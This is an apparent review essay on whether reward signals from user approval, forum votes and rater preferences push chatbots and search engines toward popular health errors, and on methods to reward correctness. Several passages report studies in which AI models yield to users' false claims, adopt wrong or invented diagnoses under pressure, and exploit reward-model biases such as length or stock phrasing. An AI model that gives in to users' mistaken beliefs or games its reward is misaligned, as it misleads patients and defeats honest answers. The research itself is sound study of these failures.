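Their reward model does avoid one form of exposure bias. It predicts the chance that each message gets a heart instead of counting hearts, so an answer doesn't score higher just because it is common. Suppose a chatbot gives a mistaken answer 800 times and a correct one 200 times, and users give hearts to 2% of the mistaken answers and 3% of the correct ones. The mistaken answer collects 16 hearts and the correct one only 6, but a model that predicts the rate would still score the correct answer higher.

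It is easier to see how user feedback could introduce belief bias. Among the messages that received hearts, Han and colleagues found many with an encouraging tone, but also factual answers that users seemed to think were correct. A user who wrongly believes in a remedy could reward an answer that recommends it. We can't tell from the experiment how often this happened, because it didn't measure factual accuracy, and hearts increased most in role-play, relationship support and casual chat.

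Developers still use such reactions, but cautiously. Han and colleagues consider them a promising way to learn what users want, provided that other rewards limit their influence. In 2026 Nie and colleagues reported that user signals remained noisy even after extensive filtering. Their main reward came from trained annotators. They ended up using only two predictions of user behaviour, a thumbs-up and a reply within ten minutes, to select example answers for the model to imitate. They still consider it an open question how to use such signals well in reinforcement learning.

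### Separating preference from the habit of reacting

Most users who like an answer do nothing visible about it. Wang, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Unbiased Reward Modeling from Implicit Feedback for LLM Alignment*, deal with this problem in data on actions such as clicking, sharing or copying an answer. They treat a copy as the product of two hidden variables:

$$Y = Y^* \times T$$

$Y^*$ is 1 if the user likes the answer, and $T$ is 1 if the user is inclined to act on that opinion. The user copies the answer only when both are 1, so the probability of a copy is the probability of liking the answer times the propensity to act. The position-based click model similarly multiplies a result's attractiveness by the probability that the user looks at it.

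Suppose 60% of users like a factual answer and half of those copy it, while 80% like a reply in a casual chat and only 5% of those copy it. The copy rates are 30% and 4%, so raw copies strongly favour the answer that fewer people liked. Treating every uncopied answer as a failure makes this mistake. If $y$ is the probability that a user likes an answer and $t$ the propensity to act, the probability that a user liked an answer without copying it is

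$$P(\text{liked} \mid \text{not copied}) = \frac{y(1-t)}{1-yt}$$

For the casual reply this is $0.8 \times 0.95 / 0.96$, or 79%.

Wang and colleagues' method, ImplicitRM, trains two small networks, one to estimate $y$ and the other $t$, from a language model's internal representation of the prompt and answer. It assigns every copied answer to the group of users who liked the answer and acted. It uses the current estimates to divide each uncopied answer among three other groups: users who liked it but were not inclined to act, users who disliked it but would have acted if they had liked it, and users who neither liked it nor were inclined to act. It then updates both networks to fit these divisions and repeats the process.

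Wang and colleagues tested the method on three existing datasets of explicit ratings. To simulate user behaviour, they randomly hid some positive ratings, with a probability that varied by answer, and checked how well each method recovered the original ratings. The table shows $R^2$, the share of the variation in those ratings that a method's predictions explain.

| Dataset | Uncopied answers treated as disliked | Best competing method | ImplicitRM |
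|---|---|---|---|
| HelpSteer | 0.12 | 0.28 | 0.31 |
| UltraFeedback | 0.15 | 0.48 | 0.52 |
| PKU-SafeRLHF | 0.55 | 0.75 | 0.79 |

ImplicitRM ranked first on all three. Most of its gain over the naive approach came from handling silent users sensibly, which several older methods also do. The gain was largest when few satisfied users acted. On UltraFeedback, the gap in $R^2$ was about 0.65 when 10% of them acted and about 0.10 when 90% did.

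Real users may be harder to model. Wang and colleagues prove that their method is unbiased if its estimates of the group probabilities are correct, but those probabilities are hard to estimate. The equations treat liking and acting the same way, so swapping their values would fit the copies equally well. Search companies can separate the corresponding quantities by showing the same page at different ranks. A chatbot company would need a comparable experiment, such as making the copy button more prominent for a random group of users. The method also assumes that every copy shows approval, although people may copy an answer by accident or to ask a doctor whether it is true.

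Even with perfect estimates, correcting for how often users copy the answers they like would recover only their preferences. Suppose 60% of users like an answer that wrongly recommends antibiotics for a cold, and 40% like a correct one. Users who like the correct answer copy it 50% of the time, because it includes useful advice on symptoms, while those who like the wrong answer copy it 20% of the time. As a result, 20% of all users copy the correct answer and 12% copy the wrong one. The correction removes the difference in copying habits, which puts the wrong answer ahead by 60% to 40%.

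### A preference model trained on forum votes

Forum votes resemble the search feedback loop more closely than any chatbot reaction does, because forums often display vote counts and put the highest-voted answers first. Rosset, Zheng and colleagues (2023), in *Axiomatic Preference Modeling for Longform Question Answering*, trained a small preference model on about 905,000 questions from Stack Exchange, a group of question-and-answer forums. The model learned to score answers with more upvotes above answers with fewer. The researchers acknowledge that votes can depend on an answer's position and that popular answers can keep getting more popular regardless of merit.

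Their training method would pass some of that advantage on to the model. In each pair of answers, the one with more votes had to outscore the other by at least the base-10 logarithm of the ratio of their votes. Compared with an answer that had 10 votes, an answer with 20 had to score at least 0.3 higher, and an answer with 100 had to score at least 1.0 higher. If the answer with 100 votes had gained most of them by appearing first, the model would still have learned to give it the larger margin.

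Rosset and colleagues then compared the model's scores with human judges' choices between pairs of AI-written answers to 500 difficult questions. The model trained on upvotes alone agreed with the judges 38.3% of the time, worse than the 50% expected from guessing. When GPT-4's answers were paired with ChatGPT's, the judges preferred GPT-4's 94% of the time, and the model agreed with the judges in 28% of cases.

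A mismatch in style is a likelier explanation than the popularity of the upvoted answers. The model had learned only from human-written answers but was tested only on AI-written ones. Adding off-topic forum answers as bad examples lowered agreement to 34.2%. Also adding AI-written answers, with and without supporting evidence, raised it to 56.5%. With further examples, including deliberately falsified answers and ones that combined the two highest-voted replies, it reached 66.8%, slightly above GPT-4's 65.4%.

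The test questions had no single right answer, so these figures don't measure accuracy. They show that a preference model trained on popularity on a forum can fail to match the preferences of the people it is supposed to model, but they don't show that it learned the forum's popular errors.

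## Search engines and language models on the same health questions

If training on human approval gives chatbots the bias that clicks may give search engines, we would expect both to endorse ineffective treatments too often. *Evaluating Search Engines and Large Language Models for Answering Health Questions* (Fernández-Pichel, Pichel and Losada, 2024) compares four search engines and seven language models on the same 150 yes-no questions, such as whether dexamethasone is a good treatment for croup.

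The questions came from the TREC Health Misinformation Track, a research competition for search systems that can recognise false health information. Its organisers based the correct answers on medical practice at the time. The 50 questions from 2020 were all about Covid-19, while those from 2021 and 2022 covered many subjects.

The researchers collected the first 20 results from Google, Bing, Yahoo and DuckDuckGo. Software picked out the most relevant passages on each page, and GPT-3, an early OpenAI model, classified them as answering yes, no or neither. The seven language models had to reply with a single yes or no.

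Search results gave the right answer 50–70% of the time, and the models about 80%. This comparison favours the models, because a model that guessed would be right half the time, whereas a page without a clear answer counted as a failure. Among the pages that did answer, 80–90% were right. A simulated searcher who read down the list until finding a yes-or-no answer still did worse than the models, and one who took the majority view of three pages did no better than one who believed the first. White's figure for Bing's top result in 2013 was 45.0%, but White used different questions, so we can't conclude that search has improved.

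Accuracy did not clearly fall or rise further down the list. It might have risen if clicks had lifted popular errors to the top. However, the researchers measured the share of right answers among all results up to each position, from the first to the 20th, and this running average changes slowly. If the first ten results were 60% right and the next ten 40% right, it would fall only from 60% to 50%.

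### Prompts and added search results

The models' answers depended on how the researchers introduced the question. They sent it with no introduction, with a sentence saying the user was not an expert, or with a description of a committee of doctors reviewing the best research. The table shows accuracy on the 50 questions from 2022, so each question is worth two percentage points.

| Model | Question alone | Non-expert user | Expert committee |
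|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 86% | 86% | 88% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 82% | 80% | 80% |
| MedLlama3 (medical version of Llama 3) | 78% | 76% | 80% |
| ChatGPT (GPT-3.5) | 76% | 80% | 90% |
| text-davinci-003 | 76% | 72% | 72% |
| text-davinci-002 | 76% | 48% | 68% |
| Flan-T5 | 56% | 54% | 74% |

Most of these differences come to a few questions, but some are large. GPT-4's accuracy also fell to 68% on the 2021 questions, even with the expert introduction.

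Fernández-Pichel and colleagues then gave five of the models passages from Google's top results. The weakest model, text-davinci-002, improved most, from 36% to over 70% on the 2021 questions with the expert introduction. On the Covid-19 questions with no introduction, four of the five models did worse with the passages. Few of the changes were statistically significant.

The models hardly ever made a mistake when the researchers gave them three correct passages, but their accuracy dropped sharply when all three were wrong, especially on the 2020 and 2021 questions. A chatbot that reads search results can therefore pick up a popular error from them, including one that clicks helped to promote, whatever its own raters preferred.

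Search engines and language models also did badly on some of the same questions. In each set, every model got the same one to three questions wrong, depending on the introduction. For those questions, only 4–23% of the search engines' top ten results were right, compared with 50–60% for all questions. One error was GPT-4's reply that some research suggests evening primrose oil may help with eczema. The shared errors suggest a shared cause, most likely the text available on the web, but so few questions provide very little evidence. Some errors also came from misunderstanding the question. When asked whether bleach can prevent Covid-19, models warned against drinking it, but the official answer was yes because bleach disinfects surfaces.

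### AI summaries and newer chatbots

These models are now old, and Google often puts an AI-written summary, called an AI Overview, above its links. In September 2026, Agnoli, Barna and colleagues (*Does the Citation Matter?*, 2026) sent Google 3,611 questions from HealthBench, OpenAI's collection of realistic health conversations. Google returned an AI Overview for 96.4% of them. GPT-4.1 then graded the summaries against criteria written by physicians.

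The summaries earned 54.2% of the points available for accuracy. They lost most of the rest by omitting information, and stated errors accounted for only 11% of the lost points. In a general check, 93.4% of the summaries contained no incorrect information. But for 2,065 of the questions, physicians had named specific inaccurate or harmful claims to avoid, and 22.2% of the summaries for those questions made at least one of them.

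The 54.2% isn't comparable to Fernández-Pichel and colleagues' 80%, because a yes or no is much easier to get right than a full answer. Agnoli and colleagues didn't grade the ordinary search results for accuracy, so their study doesn't show whether the summaries are better or worse than the links below them. The harmful claims also aren't necessarily popular. One example was advice to check a drug's level every two weeks when it could become toxic within days, and few patients have any opinion about that.

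The summaries cited only 44.4% of the top five ordinary results. Commercial publishers such as WebMD and Healthline appeared more often among the cited pages than among the ordinary results, and academic and government sources appeared less often. The cited pages scored slightly lower than the ordinary results on four of six measures of credibility, such as whether a page disclosed its funding.

Kopka, He and Feufel (2026), in *Evaluating the accuracy of ChatGPT model versions for giving care-seeking advice*, gave 45 case descriptions to 22 ChatGPT models and found that newer models were not more accurate overall. The best, o1-mini, chose correctly between emergency care, other care and self-care 74% of the time. *ChatGPT Health performance in a structured test of triage recommendations* found that OpenAI's health chatbot, launched in January 2026, recommended care that was not urgent enough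 in 52% of emergencies. It recognised well-known emergencies such as stroke, but told some patients with diabetic ketoacidosis, a dangerous complication of diabetes, to see a doctor within a day or two. These errors are serious, but they have no obvious connection with what most people believe.

### Do both systems still lean towards yes?

White found that Bing favoured yes answers even when the right answer was no. In *Evaluating Reliability Asymmetries in Chinese Factual Search and AI Answers* (2026), Liu, Feng and colleagues looked for the same pattern in newer systems. They took 12,165 yes-no questions from Chinese search logs, more than half of them about health. Between January and March 2026, they used them to test three search engines, three language models answering without search, and three AI summaries.

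The first two columns of figures below cover only the questions that a system answered clearly. A search engine's answer is taken from its first result that said yes or no.

| | Right when the answer was yes | Right when the answer was no | No clear answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Search engines | over 88% | 32–45% | 4.5–16.8% |
| Language models | over 77% | under 65% | 24.4–57.3% |
| AI summaries | over 82% | under 60% | 17.5–24.1% |

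When the correct answer was no, the search engines' results gave yes more than half the time. Taking the majority answer from three results raised accuracy further on questions where the answer was yes, but hardly changed it where the answer was no. Overall, every system was right about 73–79% of the time when it gave a clear answer. That is only slightly better than always answering yes, which was correct for 69% of the questions.

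The language models leaned the same way as the search engines, but less strongly. This is some evidence against the idea that approval training gives chatbots a bias as large as the one in search. However, the models could reply "uncertain", and even the model that did so least often gave that reply to about a quarter of the questions. If the models mostly avoided difficult questions whose answer was no, their accuracy on the rest would look better than it should.

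The answer key is less reliable than Cochrane reviews or a panel of doctors. People had judged which web passages answered each question, and DeepSeek-R1, one of the tested models, then read a passage and labelled the answer yes or no. If the passages were too optimistic about a treatment, so was the key, and the true bias towards yes is larger than the measured one.

The yes and no figures also combine all subjects. Liu and colleagues report that the search engines were right on 73.0–74.6% of the health questions they answered, but neither they nor Fernández-Pichel and colleagues break down their results by whether the correct answer was yes or no. No published figure for current chatbots seems to separate treatments that work from treatments that don't.

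The way people phrase questions may be one cause of the lean. In search, phrasing also affects which pages people see. Yun, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *This Treatment Works, Right?*, removed that second effect by giving eight models, including GPT-5.1 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, the same clinical trial abstracts for both versions of a question, such as "Does X work for Y?" and "Does X not work for Y?"

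With the evidence held fixed, answers to the positive and negative versions of a question reached the same conclusion 72.0% of the time. Two answers to the same positive question agreed only 76.2% of the time, so wording had a small effect and most of the inconsistency had other causes. Yun and colleagues measured only whether the conclusions agreed, so their results don't show whether positive wording made the models endorse more useless treatments.

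### When a user suggests the wrong answer

A stated belief can change a model's answer much more than wording does. Ping, Çarık and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Why LLMs Give In* with 500 medical questions from US National Institutes of Health websites. A language model wrote one plausible false claim for each question, and a doctor checked that it was false. The researchers then presented the claim to five models with downloadable weights, either in the user's first message or as a challenge after the model had answered correctly.

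The models adopted the false claim 2.5% of the time when it came in the first message and 7.0% of the time when it came as a challenge. The rate for challenges ranged from 0.4% for GPT-OSS-120B to 14.1% for a version of Llama trained on DeepSeek-R1's output. Models were more likely to adopt the claim when users said they were doctors. Even when the researchers put the verified answer in the model's instructions, the model adopted the false claim in 6.3% of challenges.

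Citing several fake sources raised the rate from 2.0% to 3.1% in a first message but lowered it from 8.7% to 5.7% in a challenge. In their written reasoning, the models examined the evidence more closely when they had already given an answer, which may explain the difference.

Diagnosis seems to be a harder test. In *The Patient Is Always Right?*, Manoranjan, Mock and colleagues (2026) gave nine models 1,391 cases in which a simulated patient described the symptoms. Over three more messages, the patient insisted on a wrong diagnosis without adding any medical information. On average, the models made this wrong diagnosis their leading one 23.2% of the time.

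| Model | Adopted a wrong diagnosis close to the right one | Adopted an invented disease |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 10.7% | 0% |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 15.7% | 2.8% |
| Average of all nine models | 32.1% | |

Claude Sonnet 5 and GPT-5.6 Luna were the free models in the two most widely used chatbots at the time. Older models did much worse. Google's Gemma-3-27B treated invented diseases such as "Vorliera syndrome" as real 50.0% of the time.

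The higher rates probably have several causes. A diagnosis often leaves more room for doubt than a factual question, the patient repeated the claim three times, and the models didn't need to start with the right diagnosis. Disagreement alone also had a large effect. A patient who expressed doubt without naming a disease changed the leading diagnosis more often than most of the patients who named one. GPT-5.6 Luna rarely accepted an invented disease, but it switched to some other diagnosis in about a fifth of those conversations.

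No one believes in a disease that researchers have just made up, so popular belief can't explain why a model would accept it. These failures are therefore good evidence of sycophancy but no evidence of popularity bias. Some claims in Ping and colleagues' study may be common misconceptions, but the researchers didn't measure how many people believe them. They did find that how often models gave in varied more between questions than between models. A survey of belief in each claim could show whether models give in most often to the popular ones.

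In the test of ChatGPT Health, when the description included family or friends playing down the symptoms, the advice in borderline cases shifted, mostly towards less urgent care. The odds of a recommendation shifting were about 12 times as high as without such comments, with a plausible range of 4 to 37.

### What people do with the answers

A chatbot that can answer a health question correctly may still not help the person who asks it. *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public* (Bean, Payne and colleagues, 2026) reports an experiment in which 1,298 people in the UK were given medical scenarios and asked what might be wrong and what kind of care to seek. Three randomly chosen groups used GPT-4o, Llama 3 and Command R+ respectively, and a fourth used whatever they would normally use at home, which was mostly internet search or their own knowledge.

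When given the scenarios directly, the models named a relevant condition 94.9% of the time and chose the right level of care 56.3% of the time. People using the models named a relevant condition less than 34.5% of the time and chose the right level of care less than 44.2% of the time. The fourth group chose the right level of care about as often as the people using the models, but had 1.76 times their odds of naming a relevant condition.

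Some of the loss occurred because people left out symptoms. In 16 of the 30 conversations the researchers read closely, the first message contained only part of the necessary information. But the models' replies included a relevant condition in 66–73% of conversations, and many people left it out of their final answer.

On average, the models suggested 2.21 conditions per conversation, of which 34.0% were right. Participants listed 1.33 conditions, of which 38.7% were right, so their lists were only slightly more accurate than the models' unsorted suggestions. Lay raters face a similar choice among plausible diagnoses when two medical answers disagree, although these participants had to pick the suggestions out of a conversation.

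Confident errors at the top of a search page also mislead people. In *Can You Tell Me?*, Bink, Risius and colleagues (2026) asked 261 people whether one of three treatments works. Those who saw ordinary search results answered correctly 65.9% of the time. Those who also saw an AI summary that the researchers had deliberately made wrong did significantly worse, at 43.2%. A third group had the same wrong summary plus a chatbot that taught them how to check sources. They scored 52.2%, which was not significantly different from the score with ordinary results by the researchers' strict standard.

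The treatments themselves made an even larger difference. These figures combine all three groups:

| Treatment | Does it work? | Correct answers |
|---|---|---|
| Melatonin for jet lag | Yes | 89.4% |
| Antioxidants for female subfertility | No | 41.7% |
| Traction for low back pain | No | 32.6% |

About two-thirds of participants could see a deliberately wrong summary. For melatonin, the false claim was that it doesn't work, yet nearly everyone still concluded that it does. Participants didn't report knowing more about melatonin than about traction. Pogacar and colleagues similarly found that, with ordinary search results, wrongly negative pages misled people much less than wrongly positive ones.

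The clicks were even more one-sided than the answers. About 39% of the results' captions gave only a yes answer, and about 19% gave only a no answer. Counting the first click after each query, participants clicked about 93 yes captions and 3 no captions. But this count doesn't correct for the results' position, and in two of the three treatments the deliberately wrong summary may have encouraged participants to look for a yes answer.

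Lay readers also struggle to judge a medical answer by reading it. *People over trust AI-generated medical responses* (2024) found that participants couldn't distinguish AI answers from doctors' answers, and rated inaccurate AI answers about as valid and trustworthy as the doctors'. In *But it sounded confident*, by contrast, people often recognised inaccurate advice. The two experiments used different answers, and some errors are much easier to spot than others. Readers in the 2024 study may have had some ability to tell accurate answers from inaccurate ones, since they rated accurate AI answers higher than the doctors' on most measures.

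Much of the other research doesn't compare chatbots with search or measure what people do. *A prospective randomized study of patient-centered AI for clinical visit preparation* (2026) compared three chatbots on Google's health app. No group used search or went without help. *Mapping applications and evaluations of LLM-enabled AI chatbots for health purposes* reviewed 96 articles about people seeking health information and found that most examined chatbots' answers or asked people about their own use. In *Comparing large language models and search engine responses to common orthodontic questions*, Ren and Sun (2026) report that experts gave chatbots a median quality rating of 4.0 and search engines 3.5, but these ratings don't show what patients would conclude.

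### Tracing errors to their cause

A chatbot's false claim that a remedy works may come from its pre-training text, a page it retrieved, or training on ratings from people who favoured the claim. The answer looks the same in each case, so comparing finished chatbots with search engines can't show which cause was responsible.

Agnoli and colleagues estimate that the cited pages supported only 56.7% of the checkable statements in Google's summaries. Summaries with better-supported statements were no more accurate, and those with no citations scored about as well as the rest. The model may have relied mainly on what it had already learned, or it may have written an answer first and found sources afterwards. The researchers note that distinguishing between these explanations would require comparing the same model's answers with and without search.

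Chatbots can find good evidence when users ask for it. *Do AI chatbots find what experts would?* (2026) asked ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini for studies on medical questions that Cochrane had reviewed. On average, Cochrane had included 61.9% of the studies in each response, and this share was similar whether the user claimed to be a patient, a clinician or a researcher. But Hashavit and colleagues found on PubMed that even a collection of real medical papers can overstate how well treatments work.

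The same optimism could reach a model through its training text. *LLMs Have Made Failure Worth Publishing* (2026) proposes measuring how much more often published studies report success than trial registries do in several fields of medicine. If models make more errors in the fields with the largest gaps, the published literature is a likely cause. Nobody has yet reported such a test.

To isolate the effect of approval training, researchers need to compare the same model before and after it. Fernández-Pichel and colleagues happened to test a rough version of such a pair. OpenAI built text-davinci-003 on text-davinci-002 and trained it with RLHF, and both models' training data ended on the same date. On the 2022 questions, text-davinci-003 did as well as text-davinci-002 with the question alone, 24 points better with the non-expert introduction and 4 points better with the expert one. These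 results show no sign that RLHF made health answers less accurate, but the test had only 50 questions, and OpenAI may have changed other things between the models.

Manoranjan and colleagues compared Gemma-3-27B with MedGemma-27B, which has the same base model but extra medical training. When the patient proposed a wrong diagnosis close to the right one, Gemma changed its leading diagnosis 79.2% of the time and MedGemma 48.3%. Later training can therefore greatly change how a model responds to pressure. The comparison doesn't measure the effect of human approval, because both models are finished products.

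Even a proper before-and-after test could mislead if it reported only overall accuracy. Suppose a model says yes to 70% of treatments that work and 50% of those that don't. Preference training could then have either of these effects:

| | Says yes when the treatment works | Says yes when it doesn't | Accuracy, half the treatments work | Accuracy, 69% of the treatments work |
|---|---|---|---|---|
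| Before | 70% | 50% | 60% | 64% |
| After, more inclined to say yes | 85% | 65% | 60% | 70% |
| After, better informed | 85% | 35% | 75% | 79% |

In the second row, the only change is that the model answers yes more often. It endorses more useless treatments, but its accuracy stays the same on a balanced test and rises by about six points on a test where yes is the correct answer as often as in Liu and colleagues' test. Researchers can easily tell the two changes apart if they report results separately for treatments that work and treatments that don't.

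The comparison should also use questions that express no opinion and cover only the preference stage, which the published versions of OLMo-2 and Zephyr would make possible. Cochrane reviews could supply the answers.

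## Ways to reward correctness instead of approval

Developers can try to reduce errors without first tracing every one to its cause. They can remove known biases from the reward model, ask raters different questions, or score answers against facts. Search companies have faced a similar choice about how to rank health pages.

### Removing known biases from the reward

A reward model may favour long or agreeable answers only because such answers were often better in other ways. *Factored Causal Representation Learning for Robust Reward Modeling in RLHF* (Yang, Yang and colleagues, 2026) describes CausalRM, which is designed to separate the reasons for raters' choices from features that merely accompany those reasons.

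An ordinary reward model turns a prompt and an answer into a long list of numbers and calculates a score from all of them. CausalRM splits this information into two parts and calculates the score from only one, the "causal" part. A second predictor guesses the raters' choices from the other part, and training adjusts the split to make that predictor fail. Training also limits how much information the causal part can hold and requires that the two parts together contain enough to rebuild the original list.

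To test the method, Yang and colleagues planted a false clue in HH-RLHF. They put the phrase "Sure, here is the response:" before 80% of the answers that raters had chosen and 20% of those they had rejected, so when only one answer in a pair had the phrase, raters had chosen that one 94% of the time. In the test data, they added the phrase to 30% of answers at random. An ordinary reward model then predicted raters' choices 59.2% of the time, 11.4 percentage points less often than one trained and tested without the phrase. CausalRM's accuracy fell by only 1.7 points, to 70.6%.

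The phrase expresses willingness to help but doesn't affirm any false belief, so this is a weak test of resistance to sycophancy. On TruthfulQA, a more relevant test, CausalRM scored the better answer higher 66.2% of the time, compared with 58.5% for the ordinary model. But Namjoo and colleagues' simple classifier reached 68.9% without seeing the questions, so CausalRM's gain may come partly from the answers' wording.

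Shinoda, Nishida and Nishida (2026), in *Debiasing Reward Models via Causally Motivated Inference-Time Intervention*, correct a reward model without retraining it. They find the units in its network whose activity tracks five features of format, such as length and bold text, and hold those units at typical values. When they used the corrected scores to train language models, truthfulness on TruthfulQA improved by 0.3 to 1.0 points in three of four settings and fell by 0.3 points in the other.

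*Robust Reward Modeling for Large Language Models via Causal Decomposition* (Lu, Yang and colleagues, 2026) uses how well an answer reveals the intent of its prompt as a signal of the answer's quality. This should penalize stock flattery that would fit any question, and the method picked shorter, less sycophantic answers with 87.7% accuracy. It probably wouldn't penalize a popular error, because "antibiotics will cure your cold" reveals the question as clearly as the correct answer does.

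All three methods still learn from what raters prefer. If 60% of raters choose a wrong answer because they believe it, their belief is a real cause of their choice. Even a perfect debiasing method would therefore preserve its effect and score the wrong answer above the correct one. Similarly, perfectly correcting search rankings for position bias would still leave a popular wrong page on top.

### When one correction causes another bias

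Correcting a bias can also make answers less accurate. In *Reward Bias Substitution*, Lamparth, Fein and colleagues (2026) trained a small Llama model with a reward that subtracted points for every token in an answer. They compared different penalties and repeated each training run four times.

| | No length penalty | Strongest penalty |
|---|---|---|
| Average length in tokens | 204 | 170 |
| Average confidence the model stated | 80% | 84% |
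| Accuracy on open trivia questions | 56% | 41% |

Training without the penalty did not change confidence or trivia accuracy, so the penalty caused the rise in confidence and the fall in accuracy. A model can shorten its answers by leaving out expressions of doubt, which reward models often score lower anyway. At the strongest setting, cutting a ten-token caveat reduced the penalty by 0.8 points. But confidence rose much less than accuracy fell, so having less room to work out answers may also have lowered the model's accuracy.

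The damage would have been easy to miss, because neither accuracy on multiple-choice questions nor sycophancy changed significantly. Lamparth and colleagues also prove that no score calculated from a fixed set of test answers can always distinguish a successful correction from a harmful one, even if the tester knows the true quality of every answer. The trained model writes new answers, which may exploit biases that hardly affected the test set. In the proof, the same corrected reward gets the same test scores but succeeds with one base model and fails with another.

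In Yang and colleagues' experiments with maths problems, two reward models that were about equally accurate had very different effects when used to train a language model. One was an ordinary reward model, and the other used InfoRM, an earlier method of filtering out irrelevant information. On problems from outside their training data, the ordinary model picked the better of two solutions 83.0% of the time and InfoRM 82.5%. Yang and colleagues then used each to train a language model that initially solved 80.0% of such problems. It solved 83.1% after training with the ordinary reward model, but only 49.9% after training with InfoRM. Yang and colleagues were promoting a rival method, so they may not have set up InfoRM as carefully as their own.

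Lamparth and colleagues reviewed 30 published attempts to correct such biases, including earlier work by some of their own team. None provided enough evidence that it had removed one bias without introducing another. The researchers recommend using the corrected reward to train at least two base models or select among their answers, then measuring the answers' length, confidence, sycophancy and correctness.

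### The answer that beats expectations

When most raters believe something false, a developer can also ask them to predict how other people will answer. *A solution to the single-question crowd wisdom problem* (Prelec, Seung and McCoy, 2017) proposes choosing the "surprisingly popular" answer, which is the one that turns out to be more common than people predicted.

Suppose 60% of people answer yes when asked whether antibiotics cure colds, but on average people predict that 75% will. "No" gets 40% of the answers instead of the predicted 25%, so the rule chooses "no" even though most people say yes.

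The 75% could come from people not knowing which of two possible worlds they live in. In ours, antibiotics don't cure colds, but 60% of people say they do. In the other, antibiotics do cure colds, and 90% of people say so. People know these percentages, and before considering their own evidence they think the odds are 4 to 3 that antibiotics work.

Everyone then gets a piece of evidence, and the share of people whose evidence points to yes equals the share who answer yes in their world. Someone whose evidence points to yes thinks there is a two-thirds chance that antibiotics work, so they predict that $\tfrac{2}{3} \times 90 + \tfrac{1}{3} \times 60 = 80\%$ of people will say yes. Someone whose evidence points to no puts the chance at one quarter and predicts 67.5%. With 60% of people in the first group and 40% in the second, the average prediction is 75%.

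Every prediction mixes the two worlds' percentages, so it lies between 60% and 90%. The actual figure in our world is 60%, so "yes" must be less common than predicted. If antibiotics did work, the actual figure would be 90%, and "yes" would be more common than predicted. The rule succeeds as long as an answer is more common when it is true than when it is false, even if most people give that answer in both cases.

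Asking people how confident they are isn't enough to identify the right answer. Prelec and colleagues constructed two questions on which people split the same way and felt equally confident, but which had opposite right answers. The responses to the two questions differed only in people's predictions of how others would answer.

In their experiments, the rule made 21.3% fewer errors than a majority vote across 490 items, including dermatologists' judgements of whether 80 skin lesions were malignant. It cut errors by 48% on questions about US state capitals, but by only 14% on general-knowledge questions. Most average predictions on the general-knowledge questions were between 40% and 60%, which gave the rule little chance to overturn the majority. If everyone predicts an even split, the rule picks the majority's answer.

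The rule also depends on some people having good evidence. If the evidence misleads everyone, the rule picks the answer that best fits that evidence. The rule can also reject a well-known truth if people overestimate agreement. If 90% of people answer correctly but people predict, on average, that 95% will, the wrong answer is surprisingly popular. This can't happen in the two-world model, where people know how others would answer, but real people may not know this.

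Rutchick, Ross and colleagues (2020), in *Does the "surprisingly popular" method yield accurate crowdsourced predictions?*, tried the rule on sports results and US elections.

| Who predicted what | Majority vote right | Surprisingly popular answer right |
|---|---|---|
| Students, football | 53.9% | 51.4% |
| Students who scored well on a football quiz | 59.0% | 60.2% |
| Online workers, elections | 79.1% | 80.0% |
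| Online workers who called themselves extremely knowledgeable | 77.3% | 71.8% |
| Online workers who scored well on a politics quiz | 79.6% | 82.7% |
| Mostly basketball fans, basketball | 65.9% | 67.3% |

The differences are small, but the rule tended to do better among people with tested knowledge. Relative to a majority vote, it did worst among people who merely called themselves experts. The rule may suit medical questions better than predictions, because nobody can know a future result, but some of the people asked must know the medical answer.

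A developer could apply the rule to AI answers by asking raters which of two answers is more accurate and what share of other raters will agree. But estimating those shares would take many raters for each pair, and the raters would have to judge accuracy rather than pick the answer they liked.

### Training a model with truth serum

Raters might give careless or dishonest predictions if nothing depended on them. Prelec's Bayesian truth serum, published in 2004, gives people a reason to answer both questions honestly. Someone who gives answer $a$ gets the score

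$$\ln \frac{\bar{x}_a}{\bar{y}_a} + \sum_k \bar{x}_k \ln \frac{y_k}{\bar{x}_k}$$

where $\bar{x}_k$ is the share of people who give answer $k$, $y_k$ is this person's prediction of that share, and $\bar{y}_k$ is the geometric mean of everyone's predictions. The first term rewards an answer for being surprisingly common. The second is zero for a perfect prediction and negative for any other.

In the antibiotics example, a person who answers no and predicts 67.5% for yes scores $0.50 - 0.01 = 0.49$. A person who answers yes and predicts 80% scores $-0.22 - 0.10 = -0.32$. People can't calculate these scores in advance because they don't know which world they are in. But holding an opinion is evidence that others hold it, so they should expect their own opinion to be more common than the rest of the group predicts. If the group is large and everyone else answers honestly, a person therefore gets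 the best expected score by answering honestly too.

*Mitigating LLM sycophancy with RL-based fine-tuning* (Mytsyk, Zhang and Krishnamurthy, 2026) used this score as the reward for a language model with 3 billion parameters. The model was trained on 800 true-or-false questions, each of which included a user's opinion. It answered each question 64 times and predicted what percentage of people would say "true". The 64 answers were used in place of answers from a group of people, so training needed no raters or answer key.

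On 100 further questions, the model changed its answer because of the user's opinion 4% of the time, down from 23%. Its accuracy when the user gave an opinion rose from 80% to 93%. The table compares these changes, in percentage points, with those from two methods that used the correct answers.

| Training method | Answers changed by the user's opinion | Accuracy when the user gives an opinion |
|---|---|---|
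| Truth serum reward | −19 | +13 |
| Reward for correct answers | −18 | +17 |
| Imitating example answers that ignore the user's opinion | −23 | +22 |

Without an answer key, truth serum came close to the other methods, but it required about 80 times as much computation as imitating examples. Mytsyk and colleagues trained the model only once with each method. They also tried truth serum on four other small models, and the rate of changed answers fell significantly in only one, with only one of two prompts. In longer conversations, all five models held their position for longer on average, but the improvement was significant for only three.

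It is also unclear why the method worked. A reward for accurate predictions alone, which ignored the model's true-or-false answer, reduced sycophancy by about 14 points, and Mytsyk and colleagues have no confirmed explanation.

The method is much less promising against popular errors than against sycophancy. A group of people may include a well-informed minority, but 64 answers from one model all draw on the same knowledge. Mytsyk and colleagues acknowledge that their reward will preserve the error if the model's underlying belief is wrong.

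Polling different models doesn't reliably solve this problem, because they often make the same mistakes. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) tested 15 models on multiple-choice questions. The models that got a question wrong picked the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. A majority vote was right on 84.3% of questions, compared with 90.5% for the best single model. At least one model was right on 98.4% of questions, but someone without the answers couldn't have known which model to trust. Denisov-Blanch, Kazdan and colleagues (2026), in *Consensus is Not Verification*, likewise found no consistent gain in accuracy from polling on five benchmarks, even with 25 times the computation of a single answer.

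### Raters who know more

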